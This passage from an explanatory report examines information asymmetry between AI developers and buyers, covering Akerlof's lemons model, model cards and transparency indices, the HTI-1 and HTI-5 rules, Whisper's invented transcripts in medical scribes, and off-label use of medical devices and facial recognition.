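| Who knows | What they usually know | At the 911 centre |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Training data, internal tests, changes between versions, complaints from other customers | What text the translation model learned from |
| The customer | Its cases, its staff, the cost of each kind of error, what happens without the tool | How dispatchers handle a text, and when they can call an interpreter |
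| The people affected | How they will behave when they meet the system | That they write Nepali in Latin letters |
| Nobody, until someone tests | Rare failures, performance on local cases, how carefully staff check the output | Whether translation gets help to people sooner |

The software company's representative said the goal was to respond faster to people with limited English, but nobody was measuring whether the service did this. Nobody had compared it with the human interpreters the city already provides for voice calls. Dispatchers used those interpreters for about 4,000 of 670,000 calls in 2024, so people who got a bad translation could often have had a good interpreter instead.

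Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other doesn't. The developer can correct its side of the asymmetry by publishing what it knows, but it has nothing to publish about the last row of the table.

### A market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how information asymmetry can ruin a market. His argument also applies to software. For example, a market might offer hospitals equal numbers of three kinds of triage tool.

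| Tool | Worth to a hospital, per year | Cost to its maker, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Good | €100,000 | €70,000 |
| Middling | €60,000 | €45,000 |
| Bad | €20,000 | €10,000 |

Each tool is worth more than it costs its maker, so all three would sell if hospitals could tell them apart. If hospitals can't, they will pay no more than the average value, €60,000. That doesn't cover the cost of the good tool, so its maker leaves the market. The average value of the remaining two tools is €40,000, which doesn't cover the cost of the middling tool, so its maker leaves too. Hospitals can then buy only the bad tool, at a price of up to €20,000.

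Akerlof's account fits AI models imperfectly. A developer spends much of its money before the first sale, so one with a good model would probably keep selling it rather than withdraw it, and save money on something buyers can't see, such as extra testing. Akerlof's buyers also suffer from the defects themselves, but if a hospital's patients suffer instead, the hospital may pay full price for a bad tool and never notice.

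Akerlof also assumes that sellers know which products are lemons. A car with a cracked engine block is a lemon for everyone, but the alert software in the earlier example looked useful in intensive care and doubtful in an outpatient clinic. Its developer could sell the clinic a lemon while honestly believing the product was good, and a customer who asked only about its general quality wouldn't discover the problem.

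### Why good sellers don't solve the problem

According to a well-known argument, markets can fix this without any law. Suppose the maker of the good tool publishes proof of its quality and charges close to €100,000. Hospitals now know that the tools without proof are worth €40,000 on average. The middling tool is worth €60,000, so its maker gains by publishing proof as well. Only the maker of the bad tool publishes nothing, and every hospital can infer from this that the tool is bad.

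The argument requires proof that is easy to produce and hard to fake, and buyers who treat silence as a bad sign. Both conditions often fail. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that sellers publish selectively, bury unfavourable facts and make their products look more complicated than they need to be. Makers of nutritious food tended to label it voluntarily, while makers of less nutritious food often didn't. Demand still shifted when labels became compulsory, so shoppers evidently hadn't assumed the worst about unlabelled food.

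The usual proof that an AI model works is a score on a public test, but scores are hard to interpret because the model may have memorised the answers if the questions were in its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 developers and found that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. The maker of a bad tool can therefore publish a score that looks as good as anyone else's. Hospitals that realise this will discount every score, including those that memorisation did not inflate.

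### An experiment with good and bad systems

Erlei and colleagues tested how people choose in such a market. They recruited 330 members of the public online and gave each 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned about ten pence for every correct answer.

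Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label. The label was high for every good system, but also for a third of the lemons, because their accuracy in testing didn't carry over to new cases. A last group of 30 people, who all had nine lemons among their ten systems, saw both the accuracy label and a rating of each system's training data, which together were enough to identify the one good system with certainty.

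So the accuracy label was informative but incomplete. If λ is the share of lemons, the chance that a system with a high label is good is (1 − λ) / ((1 − λ) + λ/3). The design implies the following chances of a correct answer.

| Lemons among the ten systems | A system picked at random | A system with a high accuracy label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people working alone to get about 55% right. With three lemons, a typical participant should therefore delegate even without labels. With six, they should delegate only if they have labels, and with nine, only if they can identify the good system.

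The accuracy labels changed which systems people chose but hardly changed how often they delegated. Participants who saw the labels got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten with three lemons, and 0.8 more with six. The gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. With nine lemons, the labels made no clear difference to results, partly because people kept delegating when they would have done better alone.

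Full information helped much more, but participants still missed much of the benefit. They delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could see which system was right 90% of the time. They would have got about five more of the 30 answers right if they had delegated the rest. The researchers suggest that participants overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the AI. A doctor who is accountable for a diagnosis has a better reason to want control than a participant risking ten pence.

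The experiment differs considerably from a hospital's purchasing decision. The participants had little experience with any of the tasks, while a hospital has a committee, time and perhaps a statistician. The researchers also controlled the labels, so no seller could exaggerate. The result therefore supports honest disclosure, especially of simple facts that rule out the worst products. It gives much less support to the idea that customers will use a good system well once they know everything about it.

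### The fields of a model card

Model cards are the AI industry's main attempt at this kind of disclosure. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed a card with nine fields.

| Field | What the developer writes there |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, the version, the licence, whom to contact |
| Intended use | The main uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope |
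| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and conditions that may affect performance |
| Metrics | How the developer measured performance, and the thresholds it chose |
| Evaluation data | Which data it tested the model on, and why |
| Training data | Which data it trained the model on, as far as it can share this |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for combinations of factors |
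| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks to life or health, steps taken to reduce harm |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and further tests that users should run |

If the developer of the alert software filled in such a card properly, the outpatient clinic might read under "Factors" that the developer expected different results for patients with few tests on file. "Metrics" would include the threshold at which the software catches 90% of cases, and "Quantitative analyses" might show that it catches only 70% of cases among outpatients.

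The card has no fields for what only the clinic knows, such as how many of its patients have the condition. So even with a perfect model card, the customer has to make part of the judgement about fitness.

### What developers put in their cards

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) lists 43 things that a developer ought to document, based mainly on published guidelines for ethical AI, and checks ten real model cards for them. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models that were popular on Hugging Face in early 2025. The paper also draws on three earlier studies of model cards.

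Almost all the cards stated the model's intended uses, but fewer described its limitations or unsuitable uses. All ten gave some information about the quality of the data, training or results. None explained which factors affect the model's accuracy, although "Factors" is one of the original nine fields. Only four cards, all from the praised group, recommended ways for users to reduce risks. Together, the praised cards covered 13 of the 43 items and the popular ones 11.

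Ten cards are too few to support a percentage for the whole industry, and half of them came from a list of good examples, so the typical card is probably worse. Some of the 43 items, such as a model's environmental benefits, are also irrelevant to its fitness for a job. But the pattern is plausible, because describing a model's intended uses helps to sell it more than disclosing its limitations does. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that some developers treat the card as a marketing tool.

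Developers who filled in model cards on Hugging Face often concentrated on training details and neglected evaluation, according to a study cited in *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025). *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 the site held more than 1.7 million models, over half of them with incomplete documentation. Many of those models are probably hobby projects that no hospital would consider, so the figure exaggerates the problem for serious buyers.

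The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers the companies that serious buyers consider. Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using company reports or information they gathered themselves. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Alibaba, which made the European hospital's model, was in a middle group that averaged 36.

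The average was 58 in 2024, but the fall is hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators. Still, some companies stopped publishing information they had published before. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it didn't in 2025.

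The index measures whether a company discloses information, not how good its model is. Many of the indicators, such as those on the water used in training or the company's organisation chart, wouldn't help a hospital choose a model. The indicators on testing are more relevant. The researchers found that most companies published test results but often gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests, so a hospital has to take those results on trust.

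The four companies that mainly sell to other businesses (IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon) were considerably more transparent than those that sell to consumers or to both. This finding offers more support for the theory that good sellers disclose voluntarily. Business customers may be asking harder questions and getting answers. But companies that prepared their own reports for the index also scored higher, so part of the difference could come from the effort they put into the index.

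### System cards and a particular job

A model card describes a model, but customers use a whole product, with its own instructions, filters and connections to other software. A system card therefore covers the whole product. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat trace the idea to Meta, which published 22 such cards to explain systems such as those that rank posts on Facebook and Instagram.

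OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for the documents they publish with new models, but the contents differ. According to Red Hat, OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 covers what the model can and can't do, safety tests before and after release, and outside evaluations of how autonomous and persuasive it is. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1 concentrates on safety tests under the company's policy on severe risks. It also covers attacks that hide instructions in the material the model reads, and testers' attempts to make the model misbehave.

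These documents mainly help a reader judge whether a model is safe enough to release. But a hospital that wants a model to draft discharge summaries needs to know how often the model leaves out a drug the patient is taking, and whether that happens more often with long records. A developer could include a medical test score in its system card, but the test would use other people's questions, so the score wouldn't show how well the model works with the hospital's records, search software or doctors.

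The developer's card is also limited to the developer's own system, so only the European hospital's team could write a system card for the assistant it built around Qwen3-235B. When an integrator sells the finished product, the integrator is the obvious one to write the card, but the 911 centre's integrator had passed on no test results.

Companies also publish this information in different forms. Microsoft publishes Transparency Notes, while Google publishes model cards and separate safety documents. Sidhpurwala and colleagues warn that without a common structure, customers will struggle to compare products. Microsoft's note for Face API, with its warning about people under 18 and over 65, shows that a developer can write something directly useful to a particular customer. This is easier for a face-recognition service, which performs only a few tasks, than for a chatbot.

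### A compulsory label for hospital software

Since January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 has given American hospitals an improvement on voluntary model cards. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. To get certification for a product that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, a company must give users 31 facts about the tool, which the rule calls "source attributes".

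The attributes include who developed the tool, who paid for it, its intended use, its known risks, how well it performs and how the company will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists out-of-scope uses and descriptions of the training and test data, and notes that users must be able to access the information in plain language within the software. Companies must also apply risk management to these tools.

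HTI-1 addresses two weaknesses of ordinary model cards. One is that information gets lost between the developer and the customer. Under ONC's *Decision support interventions*, the duty covers any predictive tool a company supplies as part of its certified product, even if another firm developed it. An integrator in the 911 centre supplier's position would have had to pass on some information. The other weakness is that only the developer writes the card. Certified software must let users revise the attributes, so a hospital could add results from its own patients. The software company isn't responsible for the accuracy of its users' changes, according to ONC (2024).

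In December 2025, ONC proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would cut 34 of its 60 certification criteria and "fully remove" the model-card requirements, in the words of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. ONC's reasons included a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports.

The final rule came out on October 26, 2026. ONC had scaled back its plans considerably, according to *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026). The rule removed 14 criteria instead of 34, but it still eliminated the model card requirement, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). That requirement ends on December 28, 2026, so companies still had to comply in early December.

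Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the change, sets out ONC's final reasons for removing the model cards. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. The government estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save $1.55 billion. A large majority of commenters on the model cards opposed removing them, and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software.

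That objection seems right. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert at 3 a.m. has no time to read about training data, and shouldn't have to if a committee has already read the card. How often clinicians open the card is therefore poor evidence of its value. But ONC's opponents would still need to show that committees made better decisions with the cards, and Nonalgorithmic offers no evidence that they did. FDA review is only a partial substitute, because many of these tools aren't reviewed as medical devices.

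ONC could have shortened the label instead. Bogucka and colleagues asked 235 people, including AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public, to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. Those given a short card finished faster and wrote better emails than those given a full report. The researchers had designed the card themselves, and writing a better email doesn't show that someone would make a better purchase. But the result fits Erlei and colleagues' finding that people can use a simple label well. A hospital could put five facts on the first page and leave the other 26 for its statisticians.

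From December 28, a hospital that wants the attributes will have to ask for them in its contract. A large hospital group can do this easily. Small and rural hospitals, which already test their software least, have less power to insist. They may have an advantage for a while, because companies have already written the attributes for the tools now on sale. A company that stops sharing them is probably hiding something or saving very little, and a hospital can fairly count the refusal against the company. This won't work for new tools, because a company can truthfully say it never compiled the information.

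A model card can't include some of the most useful figures. Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, is running a pilot in which AI helps decide in advance whether to pay for treatments. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. The data come from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, obtained through a lawsuit. The reviewers had approved more than half of the requests that the AI hadn't. This isn't quite an error rate, since the software may be meant to pass doubtful cases to a person. But it shows how much the outcome depends on the reviewers, which no developer could have measured before the pilot began.

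### Rewriting "not for high-risk domains"

When developers do state limits, they often state them too vaguely to test. OpenAI's advice against using Whisper in "high-risk domains" is a typical example, because the danger depends more on the task and the error than on the industry. A hospital that uses a model to draft parking directions for visitors risks little, even though medicine is presumably a high-risk domain. Restaurants presumably aren't one, but a model that leaves peanuts off a list of ingredients could kill a customer.

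A developer could replace the phrase with a statement about one job, such as drafting discharge summaries. Part of that statement might look like this.

| Element | Statement |
|---|---|
| Task | Drafts a discharge summary from English-language hospital records, for a doctor to check and sign |
| Population | Adults on general medical wards. We have not tested the model on children or maternity patients |
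| Error type | The draft omits or misstates a drug allergy that appears in the record |
| Limit | No more than 1 in 200 drafts for patients with a recorded allergy, before the doctor's check |
| Version | Applies only to the version we tested |

A hospital can test this before any patient depends on the model. It can have the model draft summaries from old records of patients with known allergies, then check the drafts against the records. If the true error rate were 1 in 200, the chance of finding no errors in *n* drafts would be (199/200)^*n*, which falls below 5% at 598 drafts. So about 600 drafts without an error would be good evidence that the model meets the limit at this hospital. Checking them at five minutes each would take 50 hours.

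If the hospital finds one error, it needs to check about 950 drafts in total to be equally confident. If it finds ten errors in the first 600, the claim is almost certainly false for its patients. A model that just met the limit would make about three errors in 600 drafts, and would make ten or more in only about one in a thousand such trials. The developer might still have been honest. Perhaps its test hospitals kept allergies in a separate field, while doctors at this one type them into their notes.

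The hospital must then decide whether 1 in 200 is good enough. That depends on how many of the model's errors its doctors would catch and how many errors they would make without the model, and the developer knows neither figure.

This suggests a sensible division of work in which the developer states the task, the population, the type of error and the rate it measured, and the customer repeats the test on its own cases and sets the limit it can accept. One line about allergies isn't enough, because a draft that gets the allergy right can still get the dose wrong. The hospital's doctors would have to list the errors they fear most, and the developer would need a measured rate for each.

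Developers have a reason to resist publishing precise figures, because a precise figure, unlike a vague warning, gives an unhappy customer something to hold them to. They can also fairly object that nobody could provide figures for every job a general-purpose model might do. But a developer could start with the jobs it advertises. For the others, it could state that it hasn't tested the model, which takes little effort and is more useful to a hospital than a warning about "high-risk domains".

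## What hospitals did with makers' stated limits

Hospitals went beyond makers' stated limits long before they bought AI. Doctors have used heart implants and surgical materials off-label for decades, and researchers have followed some of those patients for years. There is less evidence on AI products, and the best-documented case is OpenAI's Whisper.

### Whisper in the consulting room

In Whisper's model card on Hugging Face, OpenAI advised against using the model in "high-risk domains." The company disclosed that Whisper sometimes produces text nobody spoke, and it strongly recommended that users test the model in their own setting before relying on it. It named AI researchers as the main intended users but admitted that it could not restrict people to the intended uses after release.

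In *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported for the Associated Press that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool to write up patients' visits. Nabla, which has offices in France and the US, built the tool and estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits. Its customers included the Mankato Clinic in Minnesota and Children's Hospital Los Angeles. Fox reported that another company, Hint Health, had added the version of Whisper that runs on OpenAI's servers to its app for doctors.

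The hospitals bought a finished product from Nabla, so a doctor in Mankato had no particular reason to open a web page written for engineers about Whisper, one of the product's components. Nabla knew that Whisper invents text. OpenAI's warning had therefore reached Nabla, but Burke and Schellmann don't report whether it reached the hospitals.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured how often Whisper invents text. In spring 2023 they ran 13,140 short speech clips through it. The clips came from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and people without it. In 187 clips, or 1.4%, Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said. The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Inventions were more common in clips with long pauses, which are typical of aphasia.

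The researchers classed 38% of the affected transcripts as harmful, a category that included both made-up killings and the phrase "Thank you for watching!" In the most worrying example for a hospital, a speaker described falling ill with a virus, and Whisper added that the speaker had taken "hyperactivated antibiotics", which don't exist.

The percentages depend heavily on how researchers divide the audio. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, used much longer clips from the same archive and found invented text in at least 0.9% of them. Koenecke's clips total nearly 40 hours, and Whisper's transcripts of them contained almost five inventions an hour. Mei's total about 83 hours and yielded 56 confirmed inventions, or less than one an hour. At the higher rate, the transcript of a 15-minute medical visit would contain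 about one invented passage on average, while at the lower rate about one transcript in six would contain any. The lower rate is a minimum, because the team checked only some of the transcripts by hand, and neither study used recordings of doctor's visits.

Mei and colleagues found no invented text in the output of five competing services. One of them, Rev AI, also got the fewest words wrong overall. A company developing a medical scribe in 2023 could therefore have built it on a service that showed no invented text when researchers checked for it.

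OpenAI seems to have fixed much of the problem in late 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 clips that December, only 12 still produced invented text, though a random sample of 250 clips turned up one new case. Mei and colleagues published in 2026, but their transcripts date from October 2023, so their results don't show how later versions behave.

Other work suggests the flaw persists in later versions. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. This is a much harsher test than an ordinary visit, but visits do include silences, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) adds that developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's output, so the defect may spread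 to products that don't mention Whisper.

### Nabla's added checks

Nabla objected that critics were judging its product by another company's model. Raison and Humeau explain in *How Nabla uses Whisper* that the company spent three years and $5 million collecting and labelling 7,000 hours of medical recordings to train its own model from Whisper. Nabla's software also splits each draft note into separate facts and keeps only those it can confirm from the transcript and the patient's context. Doctors review the note soon after the visit, while they still remember the conversation.

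If this account is accurate, Nabla went against OpenAI's advice about high-risk domains but took its advice about testing seriously. The disclosure that Whisper invents text was probably more useful to Nabla's engineers than the general warning, because it gave them a specific fault to work on. However, Raison and Humeau work for Nabla and wrote after the bad publicity.

The fact check compares the note with the transcript, so if the transcript contains an invented antibiotic, the software may well confirm it. Then only a doctor who remembers the visit can catch the error. Nabla erased the recordings by default, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told Burke and Schellmann, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Nabla answered that storing every visit would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved, and that doctors could save individual recordings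 with the patient's consent. Erasing by default is reasonable, but a hospital could still ask a few hundred patients for permission and use their recordings to measure the error rate.

Nabla also reran the 187 clips on its own model. Raison and Humeau report in *Assessing the reliability of Nabla’s speech-to-text engine* that reviewers found no invented text in any of them. This is good evidence that Nabla's model doesn't repeat Whisper's failures on those clips, but weaker evidence about its failures in general, because different models may fail on different clips. Even if the clips were a fair sample, finding no errors in 187 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), slightly higher than Whisper's original rate.

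The company's other evidence is that in 9 million visits nobody had reported invented text as a significant issue. Doctors can report only what they notice, and it is hard to know how closely they read. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that clinicians in a 16-week trial at an Australian health service accepted 58% of an AI scribe's drafts unchanged, and that some of the scribe's output was invented or incorrect. The unchanged drafts may have been good, or the clinicians may have been in a hurry.

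Some staff may not be able to correct the output at all. IT Brew describes a survey by the American nurses' union NNU in which about four in ten respondents said they couldn't override AI-generated reports or disregard the diagnoses in them. The union campaigns on the issue, and the survey wasn't about Nabla.

The publicity doesn't seem to have deterred hospitals. In August 2026 Nabla advertised more than 130 customer organisations, up from about 85 in late 2024, and over 20 million visits a year. Burke and Schellmann identified no patient injured by an invented sentence. Neither they nor Nabla gave an error rate for the tool in real visits, so it is unclear whether the hospitals' decision to keep using it was sound or lucky.

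### Stroke alerts used as diagnoses

In their product labelling, makers of stroke-alert software such as Viz.ai state a much more precise limit than OpenAI did. The software moves scans that may show a blocked brain artery to the front of the queue, but a specialist must still read every scan, including those the software doesn't flag.

In April 2022 the FDA nevertheless wrote to health care providers that "information from real-world use" suggested they might not know about the limit. The letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), warned that relying on the software for diagnosis could lead to injury or death. It also reminded doctors that a product may not cover every artery in the brain, so a patient can have a blockage that the software wasn't designed to find.

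The consequences of the same error rate depend on how a hospital uses the software. Suppose a hospital runs it on 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a blocked artery. The software catches 90 of the blockages and wrongly flags 90 other scans. Of the 820 scans it doesn't flag, ten show a blockage. If a specialist reads every scan, those ten patients wait longer than they should. If the stroke team assumes that no alert means no blockage, it misses ten strokes. The team would still be right about 810 of the 820 patients, or almost 99%, so months could pass before anyone noticed the danger.

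In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, physician Vivek Bansal suggested that any over-reliance might come from teams trying to do the right thing for patients in very little time. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues reminder on use of CADt devices* reported that the FDA renewed its reminder in July 2023, after a study it had funded was published, but left its recommendations unchanged.

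The letter is fairly good evidence that the FDA had learned of a problem, but poor evidence of how large it was. The agency gave no number of hospitals, scans or injured patients, and didn't describe the real-world information it relied on.

A hospital that reads everything public about a device may still not learn how well it works. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 AI devices. At the time of authorisation, public documents reported clinical performance studies for about half of the devices and explicitly stated that none had been done for a quarter. Only about a quarter of the clinical evaluations gave results by age, so a stroke team with mostly elderly patients would often have to find out for itself how the software performs on them.

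### Stents outside the label

Drug-eluting stents offer much better evidence of what happens when doctors depart from a label. These small tubes hold a narrowed artery open and slowly release a drug that helps stop it from narrowing again. The FDA approved the first ones in 2003 and 2004. Their labels set measurable limits, such as the width of the artery and the length of the narrowed stretch, so a cardiologist would normally have known when a patient fell outside them. American law allows doctors to use the stents in such patients anyway.

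Hospitals used drug-eluting stents outside the makers' stated limits about half the time. Win, Caldera and colleagues followed 3,323 patients from 2004 and 2005 at 42 American hospitals in *Clinical outcomes and stent thrombosis following off-label use of drug-eluting stents*, and 54.7% of them had at least one off-label feature. Beohar and colleagues studied 5,541 patients at 140 hospitals, and almost half had received their stents for off-label or untested uses, Diagnostic Imaging reported. Patients treated outside the label did worse in both studies.

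| Outcome | Approved use | Off-label use |
|---|---|---|
| Death, heart attack or repeat procedure during the hospital stay (Win and colleagues) | 5.0% | 10.9% |
| Death, heart attack or repeat procedure at one year (Win and colleagues) | 8.9% | 17.5% |
| Clot in the stent at one year (Win and colleagues) | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Repeat procedure on the same artery at one year (Beohar and colleagues) | 4.4% | 7.6% |

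The two teams interpreted these similar results differently, according to Patient Care Online's *Registries Confirm Worse Outcome When Drug-Eluting Stents Are Used Off-Label*. Win and colleagues urged caution, while Beohar and colleagues emphasised that few patients had complications. Both conclusions fit the results, since a risk can double and still be small. A stent maker funded one study and the maker of a drug that prevents clots funded the other, NEJM Clinician notes.

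Neither study shows that the off-label choice was a mistake. The trials behind the approvals excluded high-risk patients, so off-label patients were sicker to begin with. Win and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups and still found about twice the risk. But adjustment can't fully account for those differences, because a long or awkward narrowing both puts a patient outside the label and makes complications more likely, whatever the doctor does.

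Off-label use is best compared with the treatment the same patients would otherwise have received. Going by Win's figures, about 175 of 1,000 off-label patients had a serious event within a year. If 220 would have had one with an older bare-metal stent, the off-label choice spared 45 people, but if only 130 would have, it harmed 45. The hospital's rate of off-label use would be the same either way, so it can't show whether the choice helped patients.

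*Impact of off-label utilization of drug-eluting stents*, published in 2008 by Ron Waksman and colleagues, made roughly this comparison. It matched 546 patients who had received drug-eluting stents off-label with similar patients who had received bare-metal ones, and found no more cardiac deaths or heart attacks in the off-label group. Matching can't account for unrecorded differences between patients, and 546 patients are too few to rule out a small increase in deaths. But the result doesn't support the view that half of America's stent patients had received the wrong treatment.

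Off-label use has also been common with newer stents. *Absorb® bioresorbable scaffold in “established” versus “off-label” coronary lesions* followed 3,082 German and Austrian patients who received a dissolving stent between 2013 and 2016, 75.2% of them off-label. At 30 days, 1.08% of the off-label patients (about 25) had a clot in the stent, compared with 0.26% of the on-label patients (about two). One or two more clots in the on-label group would have changed the ratio considerably.

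### A bone protein in the neck

Off-label use of Infuse, a bone-growth protein made by Medtronic, caused documented harm. The FDA first approved it for joining vertebrae in the lower back. Surgeons who had been reassured that it was safe began using it elsewhere in the spine, including the neck. Stanford Medicine's *Common spinal fusion product shown to be harmful in bold review* (2011) reports that the protein was used in about 1% of American spinal fusions in 2002 and between 30% and 50% in 2007.

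When used in the neck, the protein could make tissue around the throat swell until the patient struggled to breathe. In July 2008, the FDA's *Public Health Notification* (2008) warned doctors of life-threatening complications. An American patient-safety alert the following February, *Medtronic InFuse Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein in Cervical Spine Fusion* (2009), counted at least 38 reports over four years and noted that many patients with blocked airways had needed further treatment or surgery. Stanford Medicine also mentions reports of deaths.

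The surgeons' judgement depended on evidence that came partly from the maker, Medtronic. The Congress of Neurological Surgeons says that before 2009, Medtronic-sponsored trials had reported few or no adverse events, and that under-reporting may have misrepresented the risks. A surgeon who read the literature carefully could still have concluded that the protein was safer than it was.

Thirty-eight reports are enough to show that the danger was real, especially since the swelling appeared where surgeons had put the protein, but they don't show how great it was, because nobody reports successful operations to the FDA. Thirty-eight complications would be about one in 130 if surgeons had used the protein in 5,000 neck operations during those years, or about one in 1,300 if they had used it in 50,000. The true number of complications was probably higher, since doctors don't report every one. A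 fair judgement would also need the complication rate in neck operations without the protein.

In February 2026, the FDA approved an application covering Infuse's use in transforaminal lumbar fusion, a lower-back operation that the original label did not cover (*Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, 2026). A hospital that had banned every off-label use of Infuse in 2005 would have protected patients having neck surgery, but also ruled out uses that the FDA later accepted.

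### Chatbots nobody approved for the clinic

Doctors now use general chatbots in much the same way, but often without their hospital's knowledge. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analyses physicians' written reasons for using unauthorised AI tools at work. EU device law requires AI tools for clinical purposes to pass an assessment first, which general tools such as ChatGPT haven't done. The physicians' answers can show what they use such tools for, but not how often the tools mislead doctors or what happens to the patients.

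These physicians are mostly breaking their hospitals' rules, not the developer's. A doctor who asks ChatGPT about a diagnosis and then decides independently may be following OpenAI's rule on human review while breaking the hospital's rules. Better warnings from OpenAI wouldn't change that.

Health professionals disagree about whether to use AI only for its designed purpose. In a pilot survey described in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, some respondents feared that a strict rule against other uses would stifle innovation, and asked whether off-label uses could be approved. One compared this to prescribing diabetes drugs for weight loss. Others thought staff should use a tool only as designed, because that was most likely the use someone had evaluated.

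The case for some flexibility has become stronger as the models have improved. In *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, Rader and Brownstein (2026) point out that language models have outperformed clinicians on evaluations of complex real case reports. They also warn that early adopters are testing these tools "in a vacuum", because doctors adopt them faster than hospitals can evaluate them. A doctor who consults a chatbot on a personal phone may leave nothing in the patient's file, whereas a cardiologist who put a stent in an unusually narrow artery in 2005 left a record of the device, the artery and the patient, which researchers could later compare with others.

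An outright ban could make this worse, because doctors who broke it would have a reason not to report their mistakes. A hospital could instead offer an approved chatbot that logs each clinical question, whether the doctor followed the answer, and how the patient fared. The log would have to include the thousands of consultations in which nothing went wrong. Without them, the hospital, like the FDA in 2008, would have a list of injuries but no way to work out the risk.

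## What police, courts and drivers did with software makers' warnings

Doctors who go beyond a label usually do so to help their patient. A detective who searches for a face, a judge who reads a risk score and a driver who looks away from the road put someone else at risk without that person having a say. Software makers had set limits on how all three should use their products.

### Amazon's 99% and the sheriff's office

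In 2018, Amazon told police to use a 99% confidence threshold with Rekognition. In early 2019, the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold."

Amazon's Rekognition converts each face into a set of numbers, compares it with the faces on file and gives each pair a similarity score out of 100. The threshold is the lowest score the customer will accept as a possible match. Raising it removes wrong faces from the results, but also some right ones. The score is easy to misread as the chance that the two faces belong to the same person. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* warns that even 99% similarity doesn't guarantee a match.

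False matches also increase with the size of the collection. The ACLU's test on members of Congress involved about 13.4 million comparisons at the default threshold of 80% and produced 28 false matches, or one in roughly 480,000. Washington County had loaded 300,000 mugshots, according to Biometric Update. At the rate in the ACLU's test, 100 searches of that collection would produce about 63 false matches, and probably more with blurred stills from shop cameras. Amazon said it had run a similar test with many more photographs at a threshold of 99% and got no false matches.

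The sheriff's office's system showed deputies the five most similar faces, however low their scores, so it didn't apply an 80% threshold either. Business Insider reported that deputies weren't shown the scores. Unless someone's photograph is on file more than once, at least four of the five faces must belong to the wrong person, and all five do if the culprit has never been arrested in the county.

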